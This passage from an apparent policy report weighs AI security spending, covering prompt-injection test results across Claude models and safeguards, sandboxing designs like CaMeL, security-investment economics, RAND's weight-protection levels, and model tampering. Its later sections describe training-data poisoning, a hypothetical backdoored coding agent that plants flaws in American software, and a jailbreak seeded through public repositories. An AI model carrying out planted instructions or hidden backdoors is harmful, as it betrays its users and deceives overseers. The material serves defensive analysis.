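The difference arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In July, Gray Swan's attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 controlled a computer through its screen. It succeeded in 0.54 percent of all attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5 percent. An attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed in that scenario and might never succeed in the others. Applying the formula to the average rate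 would wrongly suggest a 42 percent chance in every scenario. The average matters less to the insurer than whether its assistant resembles the weak scenario.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If someone sends 1,000 companies the same email containing planted instructions, and each company's assistant has an independent 1 percent chance of following them, about ten assistants will do so. If all the companies use the same model in similar applications, the outcomes are probably linked, so the email may work almost everywhere or almost nowhere. The average over many campaigns could still be ten victims, but a single campaign could be far worse.

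### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic also reports the reverse comparison in its cards, keeping the model the same and changing the protection around it. One safeguard, called a probe, inspects incoming text from outside sources before the model acts on it. Anthropic combined probes with a separate filter that blocks dangerous actions in the browser test, but used probes alone in the coding test. All these models were using extended reasoning.

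| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Browser, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser, July 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
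| Coding, stronger attacker, September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% |

In the browser test, the safeguards mattered more than the model. Opus 4.8 was the easiest model to attack, but with the safeguards it did better than the most resistant model did without them. In the coding test, adding safeguards and changing the model helped about equally. Adding probes to Opus 5 reduced the attack success rate to 18 percent, and replacing it with Sonnet 5 reduced it to 19 percent. Doing both reduced the rate only to about 16 percent, perhaps because the attacks that still succeeded against Sonnet 5 were mostly ones the probes also missed. An older model answers some of Opus 5's requests, which may also explain part of the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

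The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the July result as a possible breakthrough. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios, and none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.23 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. In the September version of the test, Anthropic used attacks that testers had first developed against the older Opus 4.7. An attacker who practised against the current safeguards might do better.

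Poor safeguards achieve much less. In an earlier post on its Chrome extension, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. A company that checked only whether its assistant had a prompt-injection filter could not have told the original safeguards from the improved ones.

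These safeguards are outside the model's weights, but the frontier developer makes and runs them. An insurer that uses Anthropic's own products gets the safeguards from Anthropic, while one that builds its own assistant may have to find or write something similar. Where a weakness lies therefore does not always determine who can fix it.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025, assuming that outside text may fool a model and designing the system to limit the consequences. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the outside text and returns the information the plan needs. Ordinary software carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

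For the insurance clerk's request, the plan would be to fetch three emails, extract the customer's questions and write a draft. A planted order to forward the mailbox would have no effect, because the plan has no forwarding step and the model that read the order can't add one. If the clerk instead asked the assistant to send a file to an address given in an email, the software would have a record that the address came from an outsider, and could refuse or ask the clerk to confirm.

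Protection no longer depends on the model recognising an attack, but the assistant can't complete some legitimate tasks, or needs a person's approval for them. For example, if the clerk tells it to do whatever the customer's email asks, it can't write a full plan without first reading the email. Some attacks also remain possible, since a planted email could still put a false claim amount into the draft. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and some of Python's features make it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

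*SecureGARD* (2026) tests another system that controls an agent's tools from outside the model, running AgentDojo's tasks on the same system with five different models. No attack succeeded with any of them, but the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from 23.4 to 61.4 percent. In this test, the choice of model affected how useful the agent was but not how secure it was. Even the best model failed to complete almost four in ten ordinary tasks, though it might have failed some of them without the controls. The security result would be more convincing if the attackers had studied the defence.

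### Testing each layer of the stack

Yang and colleagues' four-layer testing framework isn't designed to show which layer is weakest. For infrastructure, it can report a flaw when it finds a program version with a known vulnerability. For an agent, it holds a conversation and stops looking for a particular type of flaw after confirming one example, which saves money. The model is the only layer for which it measures how often a large set of attacks works. An agent with a confirmed flaw might fail in one in two conversations or one in 500, so the number of findings in each layer would be a poor measure of the risk.

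Yang and colleagues compared models in a defensive role by running the same scanner for malicious agent skills with nine different models. With GPT-5.5, the scanner caught 99.0 percent of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 18.7 percent of the harmless ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it caught 96.4 percent and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent.

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. GPT-5.5 would catch about 99 of the malicious skills and raise roughly 1,850 false alarms, while Gemini would catch about 96 and raise roughly 120. A marketplace with few reviewers might reasonably prefer Gemini, even though it would miss about three more malicious skills. The choice of model can therefore affect the security of the surrounding software even when nobody attacks the model.

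### What the tests leave out

Competitions reward participants for breaking a rule, whether or not a real attacker would profit from it. A criminal has no reason to make a shopping assistant produce forbidden text if it earns them nothing. But a foreign intelligence service could spend more on a single target than the $171,800 in prizes offered in 2025. Success rates in tests therefore don't show how often anyone will try the same attack on a real company.

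Anthropic argues that its automated attackers have an easier task than real ones, who don't know how the target has set up its agent and who risk detection with every attempt. The argument is reasonable for an assistant that an insurer has built for its own staff. It is less convincing for a coding assistant that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on a private copy and send only an attack that works there.

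Test settings also differ from real ones. Anthropic chose browser scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack, whereas a company's mail filter might stop many planted messages before the model reads them. But a company might also give its agent more access than the test did, and a rare successful attack would then cause more harm.

Comparisons between developers are also uncertain because Gray Swan tested Claude without its safeguards against prompt injection but reached other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not include such safeguards. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.6 could therefore be larger or smaller if Gray Swan tested every model without them. Developers also choose what to publish. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.2 had no figures comparable to those from an outside test, in which the success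 rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3 to 78.5 percent over longer conversations.

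## From incident counts to priorities for defence

Governments and companies would be wrong to divide their AI security budgets in proportion to where incidents happen, even if the incident count were complete and corrected for uneven disclosure. A count doesn't show how much damage each incident does or how much harm a given amount of money would prevent.

Expected loss is frequency multiplied by severity. If one kind of theft happens 95 times a year and costs $1 million each time, its expected loss is $95 million a year. If another has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 billion, its expected loss is $500 million a year, although in most years it costs nothing. Marginal return is the loss avoided by the next unit of spending. Spending to prevent even a very large expected loss may be a poor use of money if nothing affordable reduces it.

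### Dividing a budget of $50 million

Suppose a public body has $50 million a year to spend on AI security. Thefts from surrounding software are frequent, while a theft from a frontier system would be rare. All the figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars a year. Spending x on surrounding software reduces its expected loss to 95·exp(−x/10), and spending y on the frontier system reduces its expected loss to 500·exp(−y/100). The factor exp(−x/10) falls from 1 with no spending to 0.37 when x is 10 and 0.14 when x is 20, so each extra million reduces the loss by less than the one before. Cutting the frontier loss by the same proportion takes ten times as much money.

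The first million would avoid a loss of 9.0 in surrounding software but only 5.0 at the frontier system, so it should go to the software. The same is true until the software has received about 6.4, when the two marginal returns are equal. From then on, the best plan keeps them equal:

(95/10)·exp(−x/10) = (500/100)·exp(−y/100), with x + y = 50

The best split is about 10.4 for surrounding software and 39.6 for the frontier system. At that point another million would avoid a loss of about 3.4 in either place, so moving money between them can't reduce the total loss.

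Spending in proportion to incidents would give the frontier system about $26,000, because it averages 0.05 incidents a year, compared with 95 for the surrounding software. That plan avoids a loss of about 94, compared with 225 for the best plan. But an organisation with only $6 million should spend all of it on surrounding software, so advisers to organisations with different budgets could correctly recommend opposite priorities.

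If the severe loss is 1,000 instead of 10,000, the best split becomes about 31.3 for surrounding software and 18.7 for the frontier system. This split assumes that the body must spend the whole budget, even though the last million would avoid a loss of only about 0.4. If the body could keep unspent money, it should spend only 22.5 on surrounding software and nothing extra on the frontier system.

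How well the spending works matters just as much. Suppose the severe loss is 10,000 again, but protecting the frontier system is ten times as hard, so its expected loss falls only to 500·exp(−y/1,000). The split is then about 29.6 and 20.4. The number of incidents is the same in all three versions, so nobody could tell from an incident count which one describes the real world.

Dividing the money in proportion to expected loss is a better rule, but it isn't reliable. In the original version, it avoids a loss of 224, almost as much as the best plan. When frontier spending works poorly, the rule avoids a loss of only 73, while the best plan avoids 100.

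### How large the budget should be

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, provided a model of how much a company should spend on security in total. It can be applied to the insurer's customer files. Let t be the chance that somebody attacks them, v the chance that an attack succeeds under present security, and λ the resulting loss. Writing L for tλ, the expected loss is vL. If the insurer spends a further z, the chance of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is:

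[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

The insurer should keep spending until the last dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar lowers an attack's chance of success by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount lowers it to zero. They examine two families of functions for S, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), in which α and β describe how well spending works. In both, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss, and often much less. For example, with L at $400,000, v and β both at 1 and α at 0.00001, the insurer should spend $100,000, or 25 percent of the expected loss.

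Willemson points out in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that exponential curves like those in the budget example obey the same limit. If spending z reduces an expected loss A to A·exp(−z/k), the best amount to spend is k·ln(A/k). As a share of A, this is ln(u)/u, where u is A/k. The limit is the highest value of this share, 1/e, which occurs when u equals e, about 2.72. For surrounding software, u is 9.5, so the best amount is 22.5, or 24 percent of the expected loss. For the frontier system, u is 5 and the best amount is about 161, or 32 percent. The budget of 50 in the original version of the example is therefore much too small.

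The limit doesn't hold for every function. Willemson constructs functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but for which the best amount to spend comes close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxes one technical requirement, it comes close to 100 percent. In a simplified example, spending z reduces an expected loss of 100 to 100·(1 − z/100)^2, so spending 100 would remove the danger. The best amount is then 50.

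*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) nonetheless reports that Baryshnikov proved the 1/e rule in full generality in 2012. Both results can be right only if the proof excludes functions like Willemson's. The limit holds if no dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. In the simplified case the share grows, since the first million removes about 2 percent of the risk and the hundredth removes all the rest. Some real measures may work like this, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet one by one until none is connected, and they could justify spending more than 37 percent.

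Gordon and Loeb also find that the most vulnerable asset isn't always the best one to protect. When the chance of a breach is v^(αz + 1), with the same α and L as before, extra security is worth buying only if v is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. Above that range, a modest sum barely lowers the chance of a breach. Their example is the news that a firm wants to sell one of its businesses. So many people could leak it that watching them all would cost too much.

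The Gordon-Loeb model applies only if the company cares only about average losses, already has basic security in place, so that new measures bring no fixed costs, and cannot change the chance of an attack. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that come in bursts. Gordon and Loeb write that they did not intend their original model for public assets or catastrophic losses. It therefore suits the insurer's gateway better than a frontier system, where a theft might harm a whole country and better protection might require an expensive new building before it had any effect.

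### When attackers change targets

Attackers can respond to better defences by switching targets. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models this for terrorism. A defender divides resources between two assets, and an attacker who sees this division attacks one of them. The attacker chooses the asset with the higher expected payoff, which is the value of a successful attack to the attacker multiplied by its chance of success. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each asset, and that value may be very different from the defender's own loss.

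Protecting one asset can make matters worse, as an invented example shows. Thieves have a 40 percent chance of gaining 1 by robbing a gateway and a 1 percent chance of gaining 20 by robbing a frontier developer. They attack the gateway because their expected gain is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the developer. The gateway's owner then cuts their chance of success to 10 percent, which lowers their expected gain there to 0.1, so they attack the developer instead. If the defender loses 1 from a robbed gateway and 10,000 from a robbed developer, the expected loss per attack has risen from 0.4 to 100.

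Bier concludes that a defender can make an unimportant asset too secure, and that occasional small attacks may be a sign of a successful strategy. By this reasoning, a rise in minor incidents in surrounding software could be good news, but only if the same attackers would otherwise have tried something worse, and most of them probably wouldn't have. A criminal who scans the internet for open model servers is unlikely to have the skill to enter a developer's training cluster, and is more likely to move to another open server.

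Payment cards are a real example of this more ordinary movement, described in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010). When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose steeply. The banks had expected some of this, but not how fast criminals would adapt.

Such movement reduces the return on protecting surrounding software. Suppose that half of the loss avoided at protected companies reappears at companies outside the programme. The marginal return on software spending then starts at 4.75 instead of 9.5, slightly below the 5 for the frontier system. About the first 5 million should therefore go to the frontier system, and the best split is about 4.1 million for software and 45.9 million for the frontier system. However, a company that cares only about its own losses has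 no reason to make this correction, because the displaced losses fall on other companies.

Attackers can also move between the layers. A spy who can't get into a well-guarded developer may try one of its contractors instead. Better security inside the developer therefore makes security at its suppliers more valuable.

Some attackers don't give up or go elsewhere. In Varian's model in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. If the defender has the lower ratio, the attacker stops trying, and the defender needs only enough security to keep it that way. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to do everything possible and still faces attacks. A thief who wants free use of a chatbot probably fits the first case, and an intelligence service that wants a leading model's weights could easily fit the second. *Economics and Optimal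 Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), which also includes a rational attacker, finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss, and that Gordon and Loeb's model generally gives too low a figure.

### Controls that protect both layers

The budget example treats the two layers as separate, but the Mini Shai-Hulud worm reached OpenAI employees' devices through an ordinary software package. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their model does not cover investments that protect several sets of information with related risks at once.

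Suppose that each million spent on surrounding software also protects the frontier system as much as half a million spent on it directly. The best split then changes from 10.4 million for surrounding software and 39.6 million for the frontier system to about 17.5 million and 32.5 million. If each million protected the frontier system as much as a million spent on it directly, the whole budget should go to surrounding software, even though the frontier system accounts for most of the expected loss.

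Securing software helps protect frontier developers only if they use or depend on it. A package registry that catches malicious uploads protects both an insurer and OpenAI. Closing the insurer's exposed control panel protects the insurer and its customers, but doesn't protect OpenAI's training cluster. Anyone dividing a security budget would therefore need to know which packages and suppliers frontier developers share with everyone else.

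### Losses that fall on other people

The public body in the example counts every loss, whoever suffers it, but a company has less reason to do so. The Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that private firms may rationally spend less on security than would be best for society, because part of the harm from an attack falls on others.

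The effect can be drastic. Suppose that a theft from the frontier system costs society 10 billion but the developer only 1 billion, and the rest falls on governments and companies that criminals attack using the stolen model. The developer's own expected loss is 50 million, and its first million of extra spending reduces that loss by only half a million. If it considers only its own interests, it should spend nothing extra, although the best amount for society is about 161 million. With these figures, the developer has a reason to spend more only if it bears more than a fifth of the loss.

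Makers of surrounding software face the same problem. A gateway's maker may lose some customers after a break-in, but the customers pay for the stolen model use. Gordon and colleagues extended the Gordon–Loeb model to such cases in 2015. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, they found that counting the harm to others raises optimal security spending by at most 37 percent of that expected harm. This limit presumably depends on assumptions similar to those behind the original limit.

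### The weakest link and volunteer maintainers

Volunteers maintain much of the code that AI applications share, and securing it may benefit them far less than it benefits users. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine into a common good. Usually the efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest effort counts, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, and under the best-shot rule, only the greatest counts.

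A build that includes many packages is close to a weakest-link system, because an attacker needs to poison only one of them. The reference stack of open-source AI projects described earlier had 11,508 packages. If each had an independent chance of 1 in 100,000 of being poisoned in a given year, the chance that at least one was poisoned would be about 11 percent. Making the 100 best-known packages perfectly safe would lower this by only about 0.1 percentage points. Attackers probably prefer well-known packages, so the real benefit would be greater.

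Varian shows that the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable a weakest-link system is. Suppose a shared library stays safe only if a volunteer protects the account that publishes it and a company protects the system that builds it. Safety is worth $90,000 to the company and $20,000 to the volunteer. If each spends z dollars' worth of effort, the library stays safe with probability 1 − exp(−z/10,000).

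The volunteer will put in about $6,900 of effort, because beyond that point another dollar's worth brings the volunteer less than a dollar of benefit. The library then has a 50 percent chance of staying safe. The company would like to do more, but its extra effort is useless while the publishing account remains the easier way in. If both wanted the greatest combined benefit, each would contribute about $17,000, and the chance of safety would rise to 82 percent. The company would gain about $18,500 from this change and would need to pay the volunteer only about $3,800 to make it worthwhile for both.

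This is compatible with Hirshleifer's finding that weakest-link systems suffer less than others from people contributing too little. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people rely on others' efforts least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. The volunteer in the example isn't relying on anyone else. Both people know that their own effort matters, and the trouble is that one of them has much less to gain. In Varian's model, people with identical costs and benefits reach the best level of effort without any help.

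Paying the volunteer does let companies free-ride. If 1,000 companies use the library, any of them could pay, and the others would benefit for free. The benefit depends on the total paid, and in Varian's model of such cases, the user with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays the whole amount. That user might be a frontier developer that has the library in its own systems. If no single user has enough to gain, nobody pays, although all 1,000 together would gain far more than the cost.

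A negligence rule might help where payments don't. Varian shows that making one party compensate the other for every failure doesn't work in a weakest-link system, because a fully compensated party has no reason to be careful. Under a negligence rule, someone pays only after failing to meet a standard of reasonable care, which can lead both parties to make the right effort. Such a rule would be harder to apply to an unpaid volunteer than to a company that sells a gateway.

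Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated 5,000 organisations and 50 ransomware groups. Requiring every organisation to spend at least 2 percent of its resources on security, about twice the real-world average, led to better overall results than letting each choose what was best for itself. They take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link problem. The result is better evidence that organisations' choices affect one another, which can happen even if security is not a weakest-link problem. The simulation covers only ransomware, so the 2 percent figure is a poor guide to how much a frontier developer should spend.

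### Whether frontier losses are too speculative

Critics could object that the example's result depends on an invented disaster. Thieves have run up large bills on stolen access to models, but nobody has confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. Anyone can justify any budget by imagining a large enough loss. Bier similarly argues that nobody would recommend spending an entire security budget on smallpox, however deadly an attack might be, because the attackers may have no access to the virus or may fear infecting their own people.

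Böhme and Moore provide a more formal argument for learning from incidents. In their model, a defender faces 25 threats but is unsure which is easiest to carry out. A defender who can add protection after each attack starts with fewer defences and lets the attacker reveal the weak points. With moderate uncertainty, this approach raises the share of rounds with an attack from 2.4 to 6.1 percent, but also raises the return on security spending from 31 to 53 percent. When uncertainty is high, a defender who must decide everything in advance buys no protection.

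This is a good argument for using incident records to protect surrounding software, where the same kinds of theft keep happening. It doesn't work as well for frontier systems. In Böhme and Moore's model, each attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from several. A developer can't recover copied weights, so the lesson from a first theft may come too late to help. The model also counts only the defender's own losses, and Böhme and Moore warn that the public may bear others.

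Even if no theft has gone unreported, the danger could be considerable. If the chance of a theft were 5 percent a year, there would be an 86 percent chance of seeing none in three years and a 60 percent chance of seeing none in ten. Leaving the loss from theft out of the calculation sets it to zero, which is also a guess. It is more useful to ask how large the expected loss would have to be to change the decision. The table uses the original assumptions about how well spending works.

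| Expected frontier loss a year, in $ millions | For example | Best split of 50: software / frontier | Best spending with no fixed budget: software / frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% chance of 1,000 | 31.3 / 18.7 | 22.5 / 0 |
| 100 | 1% chance of 10,000 | 25.0 / 25.0 | 22.5 / 0 |
| 200 | 2% chance of 10,000 | 18.7 / 31.3 | 22.5 / 69.3 |
| 500 | 5% chance of 10,000 | 10.4 / 39.6 | 22.5 / 160.9 |
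| 1,000 | 10% chance of 10,000 | 4.1 / 45.9 | 22.5 / 230.3 |

Readers can use the table without a precise estimate. Extra frontier spending pays for itself if the expected loss is more than 100, so a sceptic has to argue that it is lower, for example because the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss is below 1 percent. The sceptic may well be right. But someone who thinks a theft is equally likely to cost 1,000 or 10,000 should use the average, 5,500. At a 5 percent yearly chance, the expected loss is then 275 and the best split is about 15.8 and 34.2, much closer to the result for the severe case than for the mild one.

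The objection is stronger when it concerns how well the spending works. The incident record contains even less information about effectiveness than about severity. If protecting the frontier system were ten times as hard, the expected loss would have to exceed 1,000 before extra spending paid for itself. The objection is therefore a good reason to favour measures that also reduce observed losses, such as better security in the packages that developers share with everyone else.

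It is also a reason to spend money on finding out. Bier cites a suggestion that intelligence about attackers can sometimes be more cost-effective than defences against particular attacks. If the public body that is unsure about the cost of a theft settled the question with a study before dividing the $50 million, the expected loss would fall by about $7 million a year, not counting the study's cost.

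## Who argues for which priority, and what laws and standards require

People who disagree about priorities in AI security are often advising different organisations. An insurer can't protect the weights of a model it rents, and a frontier developer can't decide which mailboxes the insurer's assistant may read, so each can reasonably prioritise the layer it controls. The advice conflicts mainly for governments and foundations, which could fund security work on either layer.

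### Surrounding software first

Invicti quotes the design advice that OWASP published with its 2026 list: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP recommends instead that companies build the application so that a fooled model can't break anything important.

The advice rests on a comparison with databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the text can't become a command. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP sees no clean equivalent for language models, which process everything as one stream. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly concluded that it may be impossible to remove prompt injection completely, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank.

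For the insurer's claims assistant, the advice implies that the mail tool should be able to read the customer's messages but not send any. Respan also recommends that ordinary code, not the model, hold the credentials and check each action just before it happens. If the assistant proposes to pay a claim, this code can compare the bank account with the one on the customer's file and block the payment if they differ.

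A person should approve consequential actions, but only those. Suppose the assistant makes 300 tool calls a day, and ten of them send a message or move money. A clerk who has to approve all 300 will soon click "yes" without reading, but would have time to check just the ten.

Each access key should work for only one application and have a spending limit. Infosecurity Magazine lists request quotas among OWASP's controls, and Respan says a spending limit matters just as much, because a few requests can be very expensive. A limit of $5,000 a day would have saved most of the nearly $1 million that one LLMjacking victim lost in under eight hours, but only if the thief couldn't raise it. Some LLMjacking thieves controlled the victim's cloud account.

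For software packages, the controls are signatures and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A signature isn't enough by itself, because an attacker who takes over a maker's release system can get a malicious version signed. A build system would still reject that version if it accepted only files whose hash matches a version the customer has already checked.

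These controls are cheap compared with a new data centre, and they guard against the kinds of theft and break-in that have already happened. OWASP has also taken over an Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such limits while an agent is running. Its announcement gives no figures on how many companies use it.

"Stop trying" goes too far as advice to model developers. The Gray Swan competitions found large differences in how well models resist planted instructions. An application that blocks nine in ten of the actions those instructions cause reduces the danger from every model by the same proportion, so a more resistant model is still worth having. Strict limits also make some assistants much less useful. OWASP's advice also wouldn't stop a spy from copying a developer's model weights.

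### Frontier developers first

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, makes the most detailed case for protecting frontier systems, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. It focuses on weights because they combine the results of expensive data, computing and research in files that a thief can copy and use without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

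RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, eavesdropping and armed break-ins. Experts scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Eight routes were probably infeasible for all but the two strongest classes, which consist mainly of state-backed groups. Other routes are cheap. For example, one USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

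Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so incident counts based on detected attacks would underestimate the danger. Outsiders can't check this claim, and the experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about weaker ones. But the public learned of known incidents at frontier developers only after long delays, which is consistent with the claim.

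The report defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication; access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
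| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production; eight layers |

The layers are worth their cost only if they are independent. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting through each independent layer, the chance of getting through two is 4 percent, through four is 0.16 percent, and through eight is about 1 in 390,000. Those odds don't hold if one administrator's account can switch off all eight, because the attacker then needs only that account.

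Limits on outgoing data are meant to slow the theft of a model's weights, which are very large files. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the service writes a million tokens (pieces of words) a second. At about four bytes per token, the service needs to send out four megabytes a second. If the hardware limit were set at that rate, a thief who used the whole connection would need almost six days to copy the weights, and customers would notice the outage. A thief who used only 1 percent of it would need about 19 months. But RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would harm legitimate use.

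They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others considered reducing access that far unnecessary or impractical. The highest security levels would slow research, and RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, takes a middle position and considers SL3 appropriate for current models, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. It argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that less careful competitors might rush a careful company that adopted it alone. If that is right, the most demanding measures have to come from an agreement or a law.

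### How far developers have come

Most public evidence on developers' security comes from their own policies. According to ailabwatch, Anthropic says it has implemented a standard meant to make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Google DeepMind recommends security roughly in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities, but ailabwatch found no details that would make the plan credible. The Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes one developer as saying it left out such details because it expects the measures to "evolve substantially". This is a reasonable engineering argument, but outsiders can verify little without the details.

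*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers. A company that copied the best practice from each of the others would score 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent. The scores are based on documents and cover how developers manage catastrophic risks in general, so a developer with a vague policy could still have well-guarded model weights.

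Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. An unofficial copy of its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cites RAND's judgement on SL5 and says the higher requirements may be impossible for one company to meet. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the recommendations name SL4 and include protection against insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic publishes its own security goals in a roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company had started two "moonshot" research projects by 2 April. This met its goal of starting them but did not yet make any weights safer.

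Others are writing the missing specifications. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in May, begins with measures that take years, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. That order makes sense because a software update can't add physical isolation to a finished data centre. The US standards institute NIST is also working on high-security AI data centres. The agenda for its July workshop (NIST, 2026) includes talks on the SL5 work and on a RAND standard for SL3. A few days later, NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) on the threats to such centres and the gaps in their security.

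There is also disagreement about models that a developer uses only internally. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that if such a model poses more risk than the developer's best public one, it should be secured against the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. Policies that take effect only when a model goes on sale would leave such a model less protected when it may be most valuable to a thief.

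### Tampering as a neglected danger

RAND designed its levels to prevent the copying of weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that secret changes to a model get too little attention. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger.

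In their main scenario, set in 2028, Chinese spies plant text in public code that a developer then uses to train a coding agent. The agent adds subtle flaws, but only to software that looks American. Nobody notices for nine months, and by then banks and government agencies can't tell which of their programs are safe. Altering a model's weights could affect everyone who uses it, while stealing them gives the thief only one model.

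Banerjee and Aarne also explain why companies might neglect the problem. A developer has a strong reason to prevent outages because they cost it money immediately, but a hidden change costs it nothing until somebody discovers the change.

They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Reviewers who inspect samples of the training data would probably miss so few documents. If they read a million documents chosen at random from a billion, they would have a 22 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 250, and they might not recognise it.

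In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its model R1, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. This shows that an outsider can influence a well-known model without breaking into any systems. It is weaker evidence for the spy scenario, which requires a backdoor that stays hidden through testing and makes the model write convincing flaws. The models in Anthropic's experiments were also much smaller than frontier models, and Banerjee and Aarne accept that current models lack the abilities for the most sophisticated form of subversion.

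They recommend four defences: securing the developer's infrastructure, auditing training data, examining finished models, and monitoring models in use so that software can block harmful actions. Securing infrastructure also protects against theft. But a developer could reach SL4 and still train on poisoned text, because it has to bring outside data into even the best-guarded cluster. This is a good reason to fund research on tampering separately, although there is too little evidence to say whether that research deserves as much money as preventing theft.

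### Securing the software that everyone shares

A third group would spend first on securing code that both insurers and frontier developers use. Better AI models have made this more practical. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes earlier work in which GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 found 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects, and Google's agent Big Sleep found roughly 20. The forum's members are frontier developers, who benefit from being seen as defenders.

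Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a much larger programme, began in April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source code. At the launch, Anthropic reported that maintainers had already fixed several flaws the model found, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

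Anthropic also wrote at the time that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. That was to be expected at the start, but it suggests that repairs may fall behind discoveries. If a model finds 200 serious flaws a month in a group of projects and their volunteers can repair 50, 900 will remain unrepaired after six months. Attackers with a similar model could find many of them. Paying maintainers to repair flaws may therefore do more good than paying to find more.

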